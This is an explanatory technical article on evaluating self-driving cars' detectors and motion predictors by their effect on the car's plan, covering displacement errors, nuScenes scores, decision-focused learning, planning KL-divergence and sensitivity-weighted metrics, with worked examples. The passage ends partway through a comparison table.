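# Judging and training predictions of other road users by their effect on a self-driving car's plan

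## How self-driving cars predict other road users, and what the usual error measures leave out

Motion prediction means forecasting where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car chooses its path partly from these forecasts. Researchers usually measure a forecast's error as the distance between the predicted path and the path the road user actually took. Some of these errors make the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should, but many have no effect on its driving. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed planning-aware metrics and training objectives, which weight an error by its effect on the car's plan.

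### From sensor data to a path

Most self-driving software is a chain of separate components. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes prediction as the component between perception and planning and control. The detector uses camera images, radar and laser scanner (lidar) returns to list the other road users, called agents, and gives each one a position, size, heading and speed. The predictor takes the agents' recent positions and outputs their future paths, often several per agent with a probability for each. The planner then uses these predictions to choose the path or the controls of the self-driving car, called the ego vehicle.

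In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a street they built in the driving simulator CARLA. A self-driving car travels down a road with a 45 mph limit, past sidewalks full of pedestrians. Most stay on the sidewalk and sometimes stop outside a shop, but occasionally one turns and walks straight across the road at 2 metres per second.

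A woman is walking near the kerb, 50 metres ahead of the car. On a real street, the detector would first have to represent her as a small box on the sidewalk, facing along the street and moving at walking pace. The predictor then extends her path three seconds into the future. The planner in this example controls only the car's speed, using a standard car-following formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. If the predicted path leads onto the road, the planner works out the nearest point at which the car would hit her and slows down to stop short of it. If the path stays on the sidewalk, the planner holds the car's speed. At 45 mph the car covers about 60 metres in three seconds, so a wrong forecast at this moment can leave it no room to brake.

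### Error measures for predictors

Let $y_t$ be an agent's true position at time step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted one, and $T$ the last step of the forecast. The two basic displacement errors are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T \rVert .$$

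When a predictor outputs $K$ paths for one agent, benchmarks generally score only the best of them:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^{k}_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_{k}\lVert \hat{y}^{k}_T - y_T \rVert .$$

The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the $K$ paths ends close enough to the truth. Over $N$ cases with a threshold $\alpha$,

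$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\min_k \lVert \hat{y}^{k}_{i,T} - y_{i,T} \rVert > \alpha\Big].$$

The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists minADE, minFDE and the miss rate among the field's most common measures and sets the miss threshold $\alpha$ at 2 metres. The Argoverse 2 benchmark, whose official metrics *LANet* (2025) adopts, uses the same threshold. Two metres is a large error when predicting a pedestrian's position one second ahead, but a very small one for a fast car eight seconds ahead. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) introduced, therefore uses separate limits along and across the direction of travel and lets both grow with speed and time. McAllister and colleagues use "miss rate" to mean the share of an agent's sampled paths that end too far from its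 actual position, so miss rates from different papers are often not comparable.

Training mostly relies on a probabilistic measure, the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\text{NLL} = -\log q_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the observed past, $\theta$ stands for the predictor's adjustable parameters, and $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability (strictly, the density) that the predictor gave to the future that came about.

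Suppose the predictor offers two paths for the woman at the kerb. She walks on along the sidewalk at 2 metres per second, with probability 0.8, or she crosses at the same speed, with probability 0.2. If she crosses, the likelier path ends 8.5 metres from her true position, and its ADE, at ten steps per second, is 4.4 metres. But minADE and minFDE are both zero and the case does not count as a miss, because the second path was exactly right. These scores would stay perfect even if a planner that acts only on the likeliest path drove on as though the road were clear. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* notes that minADE ignores how well a predictor's confidence matches events, and adds a measure that takes this into account. Argoverse 2 has a variant of minFDE that adds $(1-p)^2$ for a best path of probability $p$, here 0.64. Log-likelihood also penalises the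 mistake. If the two paths were the only possibilities, the NLL would be 1.6 for her crossing and 0.2 for her walking on.

### Error measures for detectors

The usual scores for detectors come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) count a detected box as a match if its centre on the ground lies within a distance $d$ of the true object's centre. They preferred this to the older test of box overlap because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight position error leaves no overlap.

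Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A lower confidence threshold usually raises recall and costs precision. Average precision (AP) is the normalised area under the resulting curve, leaving out the parts where either quantity falls below 10%. Mean average precision (mAP) averages it over ten object classes, numbered $c = 1$ to $10$, and four values of the distance $d$, namely 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, which makes 40 combinations:

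$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{c=1}^{10}\Big[\text{AP}(c, 0.5) + \text{AP}(c, 1) + \text{AP}(c, 2) + \text{AP}(c, 4)\Big].$$

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP. The other half goes to five errors $e_j$, measured on boxes that match within 2 metres: position in metres, size, heading in radians, velocity in metres per second, and attributes such as sitting or standing:

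$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, e_j)\big)\Big].$$

The second half of the score separates two detectors from the original results that had almost the same mAP. PointPillars, which uses lidar, had an mAP of 30.5% and an NDS of 45.3%, while MonoDIS, which uses only camera images, had an mAP of 30.4% and an NDS of 38.4%. Much of the gap in NDS came from velocity, where the average error was 0.32 metres per second for PointPillars and 1.55 for MonoDIS. The formula caps every error at 1, so MonoDIS got no credit for velocity, and its score would have been the same with an average error of 5 metres per second.

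Both scores are still in use; for example, *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out the same protocol. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that neither score accounts for an object's distance from the ego vehicle. A parked car far behind the ego vehicle therefore counts as much as a car braking in front of it.

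### Open loop and closed loop

All of these measures belong to open-loop evaluation, which scores outputs on recorded data, so a predictor's outputs can't change what happens next. Closed-loop evaluation has the planner drive on the outputs, in a simulator or on a road, and scores the driving. McAllister and colleagues use a simulated street, where a run succeeds if the car covers 200 metres without incident and fails if it hits a pedestrian or takes more than 60 seconds. Without the time limit, a car could avoid failing by never moving. The researchers also log average speed and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as signs of efficiency and comfort.

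An evaluation can include a planner and still be open-loop. For several planning-aware metrics, researchers run a planner on each recorded frame and note what it would have done, but its choices don't change the frames that follow.

Wang and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks test prediction in isolation and in open loop, and that a better prediction module does not necessarily make a better system. In experiments, displacement error has proved a weak guide to closed-loop driving performance, which supports their view.

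### Equal errors with unequal effects

ADE and FDE measure how far a predicted path is from the real one, but not in which direction it is wrong. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) illustrate this in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* with a human driver who is about to turn right next to a self-driving car. Two predictions of the turn are equally far from the path the driver will really take, so they have the same ADE and FDE. One leads towards the self-driving car, whose planner responds with an evasive manoeuvre, while the other leads away and doesn't change the plan. They also ran a small simulation of two vehicles meeting head-on, in which one predicted path veered into the self-driving car's way and another steered clear of it. Both predictions had an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15.

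This is not a rare coincidence, because FDE is the same everywhere on a circle around the true endpoint, while only part of that circle may lie in the ego vehicle's lane. The miss rate has the same problem because it only applies a threshold to that distance. Likelihood does not solve it either. If two predictors spread their probability in the same round, bell-shaped way around the two wrong paths, the truth is equally probable under both.

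McAllister and colleagues give a second example, which concerns the balance between agents. One pedestrian walks ahead of the ego vehicle and another behind it. If the two move independently, the NLL of the scene splits into a sum:

$$-\log q_\theta(y^{\text{ahead}}, y^{\text{behind}} \mid x) = -\log q_\theta(y^{\text{ahead}} \mid x) - \log q_\theta(y^{\text{behind}} \mid x).$$

Each term has a weight of one, so a predictor that improves on the pedestrian behind and gets worse by the same amount on the one ahead keeps the same score, although the car is far more likely to meet the pedestrian ahead. If the two pedestrians influence each other, the second term becomes the NLL of one path given the other, but the weights are still equal.

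Averaging displacement error over agents has the same flaw, and the way benchmarks choose agents does little to correct it. The standard test on the Waymo dataset requires predictions for up to eight agents per scene, although 46% of the scenes contain more than 32. The selection favours agents that turn or change speed, which makes the test harder, but an agent that is hard to predict can have no effect on the car's plan.

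### Decision-focused learning

The same difficulty arises wherever one program predicts and another acts on the prediction, and it arose in other fields before self-driving cars. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that train a predictive model to improve the decisions based on its predictions. It contrasts these with the usual procedure, which trains the model for accuracy and then passes its output to an optimiser.

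Their central notion is regret. In driving terms, let $a^*(\hat{y})$ be the plan that the planner picks when it receives the prediction $\hat{y}$, and let $U(a, y)$ be the utility of plan $a$ when the other agents really do $y$. Then

$$\text{Regret}(\hat{y}, y) = U\big(a^*(y), y\big) - U\big(a^*(\hat{y}), y\big).$$

This regret is the utility lost by acting on the prediction instead of the truth. Mandi and colleagues write it with costs instead of utilities, which reverses the signs. Regret cannot be negative if the planner finds the plan that maximizes $U$. A perfect prediction always has zero regret, but so do many imperfect ones.

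Mandi and colleagues illustrate this with a decision-maker who may take only one of two items. The items' true values are 2.5 and 3, so the second is the right choice.

| Predicted values | Squared error | Item chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 1 | second | 0 |
| 2.5 and 2 | 1 | first | 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 4 | 2 | second | 0 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 4 | second | 0 |

The last prediction has four times the squared error of the second and costs nothing.

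If a predictor were perfect, it would serve every planner perfectly, which seems to be a reason to simply keep making predictors more accurate. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) accept that premise but point out that all models make errors, so something has to determine which errors they make. Ordinary likelihood training also determines this, by trading off accuracy in some situations against accuracy in others. The modeller never sees that trade-off, and it may be wrong for the task.

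A deliberately crude predictor shows how this happens. It assigns every pedestrian the same probability of stepping into the road. In this example, pedestrians ahead of the car step out 30% of the time and those behind it 10% of the time, and the training data contain nine pedestrians behind for every one ahead. Maximum-likelihood training would set the probability to the overall average, 12%, which is less than half the true risk for the pedestrians ahead, who matter most to the car. Training only on the pedestrians ahead would give 30%, three times the true risk for those behind. A predictor with a separate probability for each group, and enough data to fit both, would avoid this conflict. The case for weighting errors by their effect on the car's plan is therefore strongest when a model is small for its task or when relevant examples are rare, as pedestrians stepping out in front of cars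 are in any dataset.

Donti and colleagues' method, task-based learning, passes the model's prediction to an optimiser, computes how badly the resulting decision turns out (the task loss), and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss. In tests on stocking an inventory, scheduling power generation and trading with a battery, it beat both likelihood training and a method that learned decisions directly, without a predictive model. They also note that in driving, mistaking a pedestrian for a tree matters more than mistaking a garbage can for a tree, even though both errors reduce a classifier's accuracy equally. They add that in practice one typically wants a weighted mixture of likelihood and task loss.

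The other precedents come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and then plans with that model. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called likelihood-style training "an overkill" for this purpose. Their loss compares the true distribution $P^*$ of the next state $x'$ with the learned one $\hat{P}$ only through a value function $V$, which gives the reward to expect from each state onwards:

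$$\Big|\int \big(P^*(dx') - \hat{P}(dx')\big)\,V(x')\Big|.$$

Since nobody knows $V$ in advance, they take the worst case over all the value functions the planner might use. A year later, Farahmand explained in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* that a model that fits closely, as measured by likelihood, also has a small value-aware loss, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if every state had the same value, the loss would be zero however badly the model fitted.

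In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem of optimising one objective in the hope of improving another. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward that a controller earned by using it. Likelihood and reward tended to rise together on data from expert runs, but showed no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states. They then altered the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller do worse. Reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. This proves that a good likelihood does not guarantee a high reward, but because they searched for the failure on purpose, it is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models.

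Lambert and colleagues also tried to remedy this by giving more weight to training examples near the best known course of action. This helped when data were scarce, which is consistent with the argument from limited data, but it requires knowing the best course beforehand. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) later surveyed a range of remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, still starts from the premise that better predictions do not in general lead to better decisions.

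McAllister and colleagues explain why these methods are hard to apply to driving. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but there is no agreed formula for good driving, so the $U$ in the definition of regret is open to dispute. Many of the methods also need derivatives through the planner to measure how a small change in the prediction alters the decision, but the planners in real cars often contain hand-written rules that cannot be differentiated.

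## Scoring a detector by how much it changes the plan

A score for detectors can avoid both difficulties because it only has to compare plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice on the same moment of recorded driving, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how much the two results differ. It needs no formula for good driving and no derivatives through the planner. It is open-loop because the planner never drives the car.

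### The formula

Their planner does not return a single path. For each of several moments in the next few seconds, it gives every position on the ground a probability that the ego vehicle will be there. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one such distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over positions $c$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} .$$

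It is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. PKL adds up the divergences over the planning horizon $T$:

$$\text{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0<\Delta\le T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_\theta\big(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*_{\le t}\big)\,\Big\|\,p_\theta\big(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s_{\le t})\big)\Big).$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the ego vehicle's position $\Delta$ seconds after the present time $t$, and $o^*$ is the set of true objects as human annotators marked them. The detector $A$ turns the sensor data $s$ into a list of objects, and $\theta$ is the planner's parameters. A detector's PKL on a dataset is its average over the recorded moments, and lower is better.

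mAP and NDS first have to decide which detected box belongs to which real object. PKL needs no such matching, because it compares only what the planner does with the two lists.

A detector that reproduces the true objects exactly has a PKL of zero with any planner. But a PKL of zero does not imply perfect detection, because a planner that ignored its input would give every detector a zero. Zero regret does not imply perfect detection either. However, regret measures lost utility, while PKL measures only how much the plan changed, and a changed plan is not necessarily worse, as *ExceptionDrive* (2026) also observes.

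### What the formula assumes

The formula contains only the ego vehicle's positions, although an error in its perception could change how everyone on the road moves. Philion and colleagues start by comparing two joint distributions of all road users' future positions, one in which everyone perceives perfectly and one in which only the ego vehicle perceives with errors. Three assumptions reduce this comparison to the formula above.

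Philion and colleagues assume that nobody takes in new information during the horizon, so everyone acts for the next few seconds on what they knew at the start. If a detector misses a cyclist in one frame and finds him half a second later, a real car can correct its course, but PKL compares plans made as though the car would never get another list of detections after the faulty one. The assumption also excludes a pedestrian who steps back on seeing that the car isn't slowing down. The researchers call this their most important assumption and defend it for short horizons, where good perception at the start lets a car anticipate events.

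They also assume that road users act independently, which they say follows from the lack of new observations. The joint probability is then a product with one factor for each road user. The other road users perceive perfectly in both cases, so their factors are the same in the numerator and denominator and cancel, leaving only the ego vehicle's factor. The independence assumption excludes interactions such as two drivers working out who goes first through a narrow gap. Because of it, PKL also doesn't measure how a needless stop affects the truck behind.

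The last assumption is that the ego vehicle's positions at different time steps are independent. The derivation does not require this, but their planner assumes it by producing a separate distribution for each step. These distributions do not record which positions belong to the same path. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the planner gives equal probability to passing it on the left and on the right. Half the probability then lies on each side at every step. The same distributions would also describe a car that jumped from one side to the other every quarter of a second, so PKL could not distinguish the two cases.

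### The planner

Philion and colleagues built a planner for this purpose, a neural network of the kind normally used on images. Its input is a view of the scene from above, reaching 17 metres behind the ego vehicle, 60 metres ahead and 38.5 metres to either side. This view is divided into about 66,000 cells, each 0.3 metres square.

The input has eight layers. Three come from the map and mark pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks. The other five show the boxes of the surrounding objects now and at half-second intervals over the past two seconds. The output is fifteen heat maps of the ego vehicle's likely position, one for every quarter of a second up to 3.75 seconds ahead, though descriptions of PKL usually give four seconds. The code that Philion and colleagues released limits each heat map to positions that the data show a car can reach in that time.

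These inputs determine which errors can affect PKL. Each moment has a single layer for all objects, so only the size and movement of a box distinguish a pedestrian from a car. Putting the wrong label on a correct box would therefore lower a detector's mAP score but leave its PKL score unchanged. The layers also contain no confidence values, so someone has to choose how confident the detector must be before a box counts. mAP avoids that choice by covering the whole range of thresholds.

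The planner learns by imitation. It is trained, as predictors usually are, to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the paths that cars actually took, here given the true objects. Its "plan" is therefore a forecast of where a driver would go in this situation. The vehicles that recorded nuScenes supply relatively few paths, so the researchers treated every annotated car in the training scenes as the ego vehicle, which gave them 1,216,412 paths.

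Philion and colleagues tested the planner on 4,135 paths of the recording vehicles. The position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from the true one, compared with 1.47 metres for a planner trained only on the recording vehicles. It picked exactly the right cell 19% of the time. They claim only that the planner is good enough for its heat maps to reflect what matters for driving. Still, every PKL score depends on this one planner, and another might rank detectors differently.

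### Why the direction matters

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the planner distinguishes only two positions two seconds ahead, one just short of a pedestrian crossing and one on it. With the true objects, which include a pedestrian walking towards the crossing, it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A detector places the pedestrian too far from the kerb, and with its output the planner gives them 0.6 and 0.4. For this one step, PKL is

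$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}.$$

In the opposite direction, the divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.243 + 0.555 \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

PKL and its reverse are both averages of the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. PKL averages over the positions where the car would go if its detections were correct, and the reverse averages over the positions where the car would go given the detector's actual output.

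This can change which of two detectors wins. Imagine a second detector that wrongly places the pedestrian on the crossing already, so that the planner becomes almost certain to stop:

| Detector's error | Probabilities with detected objects | PKL | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian too far from the kerb | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Pedestrian already on the crossing | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

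PKL gives a better score to the detector that quadruples the probability of driving onto the crossing than to the one that makes the car more cautious. The reverse divergence would rank them the other way round. PKL grows without limit as the detector's output brings the planner closer to ruling out a position that it would have considered with the true objects. Probability added elsewhere raises PKL only by reducing the probability of the positions the planner would have considered. A safety engineer might well want the opposite ranking, at least when the added probability is on a crossing with a pedestrian nearby.

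The example also gives no distances, and PKL would be 0.23 whether the two positions were 30 centimetres or 30 metres apart. Real heat maps spread over neighbouring cells, so a small shift in the plan usually leaves some overlap and a low score. But once two heat maps barely overlap, PKL is a poor guide to how far apart they are.

### Artificial errors and a real detector

Philion and colleagues first checked that PKL gets worse when detections get worse. They started from the true boxes in nuScenes and added random errors to position, heading or size, deleted boxes at random, or inserted false ones. PKL and NDS both worsened in all five cases. NDS penalizes these errors by design, whereas PKL has no explicit penalty for them and worsens only because the planner's output changes. Heading errors affected PKL more than NDS, which is plausible because the direction a car faces strongly suggests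 where it will go next.

The more informative tests kept the number of errors fixed and changed which objects they affected. The researchers deleted five vehicles per scene, choosing them by their speed or their distance from the ego vehicle. NDS stayed about the same, but PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They then deleted objects one at a time and coloured each by the resulting PKL. The objects with the highest PKL were intuitively important, though not always the nearest. To test false detections, they placed an imaginary one-metre-square object at each point of a grid around the car, and the highest scores lay mostly along the car's most likely path.

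These results show that the planner responds sensibly to context, but not that the size of its response is right. A score that gave more weight to near and fast objects would also have passed the deletion tests, although it would have missed the cases where a more distant object mattered more.

They also ranked real errors, using the published output of MEGVII, a leading detector at the time. In the moment with the worst PKL, MEGVII detects a nonexistent vehicle directly in front of the car, so the truck ahead seems to be moving backwards. The planner predicts that the car will stop, but with the true objects it predicts that the car will continue. Most of the other low-ranked moments also contain false objects close to the car. This fits the direction of the divergence, because a false obstacle takes probability away from the path the car would otherwise follow.

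In the moment with the best PKL, the ego vehicle is waiting at a traffic light. MEGVII falsely detects several pedestrians, but these errors don't affect the plan because the car is going to stay where it is. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can matter elsewhere, writing that a self-driving taxi crucially needs to detect people on the sidewalk accurately. They propose PKL as an alternative to scores that ignore context, without recommending that anyone rely on it alone.

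### The human study

Philion and colleagues tested whether PKL matches human judgements of danger. They generated pairs of faulty detections for the same scene, chosen so that NDS gave one of the pair a worse score and PKL gave the other a worse score. Most of the errors were mild, with positions and sizes off by about 10 centimetres and headings by about 4 degrees. Each object also had a 5% chance of going missing, and every frame contained exactly one false object. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing service Mechanical Turk watched both versions as two-second animations and chose the more dangerous one. The researchers called the car Herbie to encourage the workers to sympathise with it.

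People gave 730 responses on 75 scenes, and 79% of the responses favored PKL. The two scores disagreed on every pair shown, so this figure does not measure how often PKL matches human judgement in general. The responses are also not independent, because each scene drew about ten of them.

NDS is a weak baseline here too, because it ignores where an object is, while people asked about danger will naturally look at what is near the car or in its way. A simple score weighted by distance might have beaten NDS by a similar margin, but the study did not include one. NDS is also a score for a whole dataset, so the researchers had to construct a local version for short stretches of driving. The average of the local version came reasonably close to the real NDS.

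Philion and colleagues themselves say it isn't clear whether all the workers fully understood the task. Many of the workers' comments pointed to the right errors, such as a missed vehicle behind the car, but some workers wrote things like "Herbie runs into an object", apparently mistaking a false detection for an actual collision. A worker who took a false object in the car's path for a crash would call the error dangerous, and PKL also ranks such errors as severe, so this misunderstanding could have raised the 79%.

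### Re-scoring the nuScenes entries

Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) report in *nuScenes Revisited* that the nuScenes benchmark's detection task has measured PKL since an update in 2020, although NDS remains the primary metric. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to the detectors entered in the benchmark. Two of the five authors had helped create PKL, and two others had helped create nuScenes.

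PKL and mAP were somewhat correlated. Replacing mAP with PKL might therefore reorder detectors of similar quality but have little effect on which detectors count as good or bad.

Where the two scores disagree, PKL may be picking up differences that mAP misses, but the correlation between them does not establish this. A detector that misses most objects will do badly on any sensible score, and a few such entries raise the correlation. When detectors are nearly equal, small differences and chance can decide their order. Only a test of actual driving would show which score is right.

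A few moments can dominate a detector's average PKL, so chance could play a large part in the score. The code that Philion and colleagues released includes a demonstration that uses a small sample of nuScenes to score an artificial detector that reports no objects. Its PKL has a mean of 54.6 but a median of 13.1. The worst moment scores 256.7 and the best 0.28, so in at least one moment the planner's predictions were nearly the same with or without the objects as input. When two good detectors differ in their mean PKL, the difference may come from a handful of scenes. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), which also uses PKL, reports both the mean and the median.

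PKL also depends on what the ego vehicle is doing. If the vehicle is going to stay still, as it was at the traffic light when MEGVII scored best, a detection error can hardly change its plan. A quiet road may also keep the score low, because the planner has fewer objects to react to.

PKL thus depends on the scene as well as the detector. Its designers intended this, since they wanted to judge errors in context, but it limits the comparisons that the score allows. Two detectors can be compared on the same recordings, but one detector might score better at night than by day merely because the roads were emptier. Adding recordings of cars waiting at red lights would also tend to lower every detector's average PKL without improving any detector.

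Another limitation is that the planner behind PKL has no route goal. A real planner receives the car's route, such as a left turn at the next junction, but none of the eight input layers contains this information. PKL's planner therefore has to spread its probability over all the ways a driver might go.

Suppose it gives equal probability to going straight on and turning left, and the car's route goes straight on. A false object in the side street reduces the probability of the left turn to 0.1. For a single step, PKL is then

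$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats},$$

more than twice the figure for the misplaced pedestrian at the crossing. A planner that knew the route would have put nearly all its probability on going straight on in both cases, and the score would have been close to zero. The same gap can also hide errors. If the false object blocks the road straight ahead, which the car does intend to take, it affects only the half of the probability that the planner had put there. Adding the route as another input would be a natural remedy, at least for the recording vehicles, whose later path is known.

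### Planners that return a single path

PKL needs a planner that produces probabilities, but many planners return only one path. McAllister and colleagues avoid KL-based losses because such losses assume real randomness in the controller or the data. If both distributions put all their probability on a single point, the KL divergence is zero when the points coincide and infinite otherwise, however close they are.

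Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, get round this by blurring the points. They were not comparing a detector with the truth. To make simulation faster, they had replaced a slow detector with a surrogate, a small network that imitates its errors at random, and wanted to know whether the car would drive the same way with either. Let $z_t$ be the position that the planner chooses for step $t$ with the real detector, and $z_t^{(k)}$ the position it chooses with the $k$-th of $n$ random outputs from the surrogate. They put a bell curve of width $h$ around each of the surrogate's positions and average the curves, which gives the point $z_t$ a finite probability density. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of this average, summed over the steps. Jensen's inequality implies that the logarithm of an average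 is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and so

$$\text{PKL} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\big(z_t - z_t^{(k)}\big)^2}{2h^2} + \log\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,h\big)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared distance between the plans, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. Sadeghi and colleagues equate it with the mean distance, but squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so one gap of 4 metres counts as much as sixteen gaps of 1 metre.

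Comparing a detector with the truth is simpler, because there is only one plan on each side. Let $a_t$ be the position planned with the true objects and $b_t$ the one planned with the detected objects. If both get the same round blur of width $h$, the divergence can be calculated exactly:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lVert a_t - b_t \rVert^2}{2h^2}.$$

With a width $h$ of 1 metre, plans that are 1 metre apart at some step contribute 0.5 nats, and plans 3 metres apart contribute 4.5. The choice of $h$ is arbitrary, but changing it multiplies every detector's score by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged. The score now depends only on the distance between positions, which had no effect in the two-position example.

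The drawback is that the score no longer reflects changes in the planner's confidence. In the crossing example, a planner that always picked the likeliest position would stop short in both cases, since the probabilities of stopping short, 0.9 and 0.6, are both more than half. The distance between the plans would be zero, even though the detector's error had made driving on four times as probable. Conversely, if the planner is undecided and an error shifts the probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the planner switches to the other position even though the divergence is less than a thousandth of a nat.

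Sadeghi and colleagues used the unsquared distance in closed-loop CARLA simulations. The ego vehicle followed a faster car, which suddenly changed lane and revealed a parked car. When the planner received the true positions, it needed less than a tenth of its maximum braking. When it received the output of a lidar detector called PIXOR, it braked late and as hard as it could. The ego vehicle's positions in the two runs differed by 4.9 metres on average. When the surrogate replaced PIXOR, the positions differed from those in the PIXOR run by an average of 0.4 metres.

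*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* scored detectors by such distances between plans, computed from logged frames, and found that the distances correlated less strongly with driving performance in CARLA than NDS or average precision did. This is evidence against using distances between single plans, but only indirect evidence against PKL, which the study did not compute.

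## Weighting errors by the sensitivity of a planning cost

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) avoids PKL's dependence on one neural planner by replacing the planner with a cost function, a formula that rates how undesirable a driving situation is. The method weights ordinary errors such as ADE by planning sensitivity, which is how steeply the cost changes when an agent's detected or predicted position moves slightly. It therefore covers predictors as well as detectors.

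### Should a metric depend on one planner?

Ivanovic and Pavone set four requirements for such a metric. It should penalise a dangerous error more than a harmless one of the same size. It should not rely on any particular planner. It should be fast enough to compute on large datasets, and people should be able to interpret it.

The second requirement excludes PKL and the obvious way of extending it to predictors, which is to run a planner on the predicted and the true futures and compare the plans. Ivanovic and Pavone argue that engineers use different planners, so a score based on one planner is of limited use to those who use another. A planner may also need predictions in a certain format, which favours the predictors that produce it. When a score gets worse, it is also hard to tell whether the detector or the planner caused this, because a better planner might have handled the same error.

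McAllister and colleagues take the opposite view. They assume access to the controller that will drive the car at test time, and see this as an advantage because it improves performance with that controller. They contrast their metrics with an earlier method that generates possible paths along the lanes to approximate what any reasonable controller would do. A real controller already takes the road layout into account, so the designer of the metric doesn't have to decide how much worse an error on the road is than one on the sidewalk.

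The metric that Li and Yang (2023) propose in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* also depends on a planner. They write that this dependence is "not necessarily a drawback", on the condition that engineers verify the planner before using it in a metric and compare scores only if they come from the same planner.

One of their experiments shows why the planner matters. Two cars travel at 14 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle that the detector has missed. One car limits its braking for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, while the other brakes harder and needs about 20. If the obstacle is 25 metres away, the first car would hit it even with perfect detection, but the second could have stopped. The missed detection causes a collision only for the second car, and a metric that gave both cars the same score would hide this difference.

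Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, provide some evidence on how often a change in perception helps one driving system and harms another. They took frames from nuScenes, replaced a low-resolution detector's output with the same detector's output at a higher resolution, and checked whether this improved the decisions of a simple braking controller and of the neural planner behind PKL. The change affected both systems in 79 frames, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other, which is roughly what chance would produce. Some of these opposite effects may come from the scoring, because they judged the braking controller by whether it braked as the scene required and the planner by its distance from the recorded path.

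They found a similar difference on nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving scenarios. The higher resolution changed the safety score of one published planner, PDM-Closed, in 45 of 1,440 situations. It changed the score of the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that controlled the car in McAllister and colleagues' street, in only 5.

Cong and Luong also tested whether a metric can identify the frames where better detection is worth having. For each metric, they chose the 20% of frames in which the higher resolution improved the score most. They then calculated how much of the largest possible improvement in decisions this choice achieved:

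| Metric used to choose frames | Braking controller | PKL's planner, judged by the recorded path | PKL's planner, judged by its own plan given true objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| PKL | 24% | 36% | 87% |
| TIP | 17% | 38% | 85% |
| Risk-weighted detection error | 58% | 18% | 46% |

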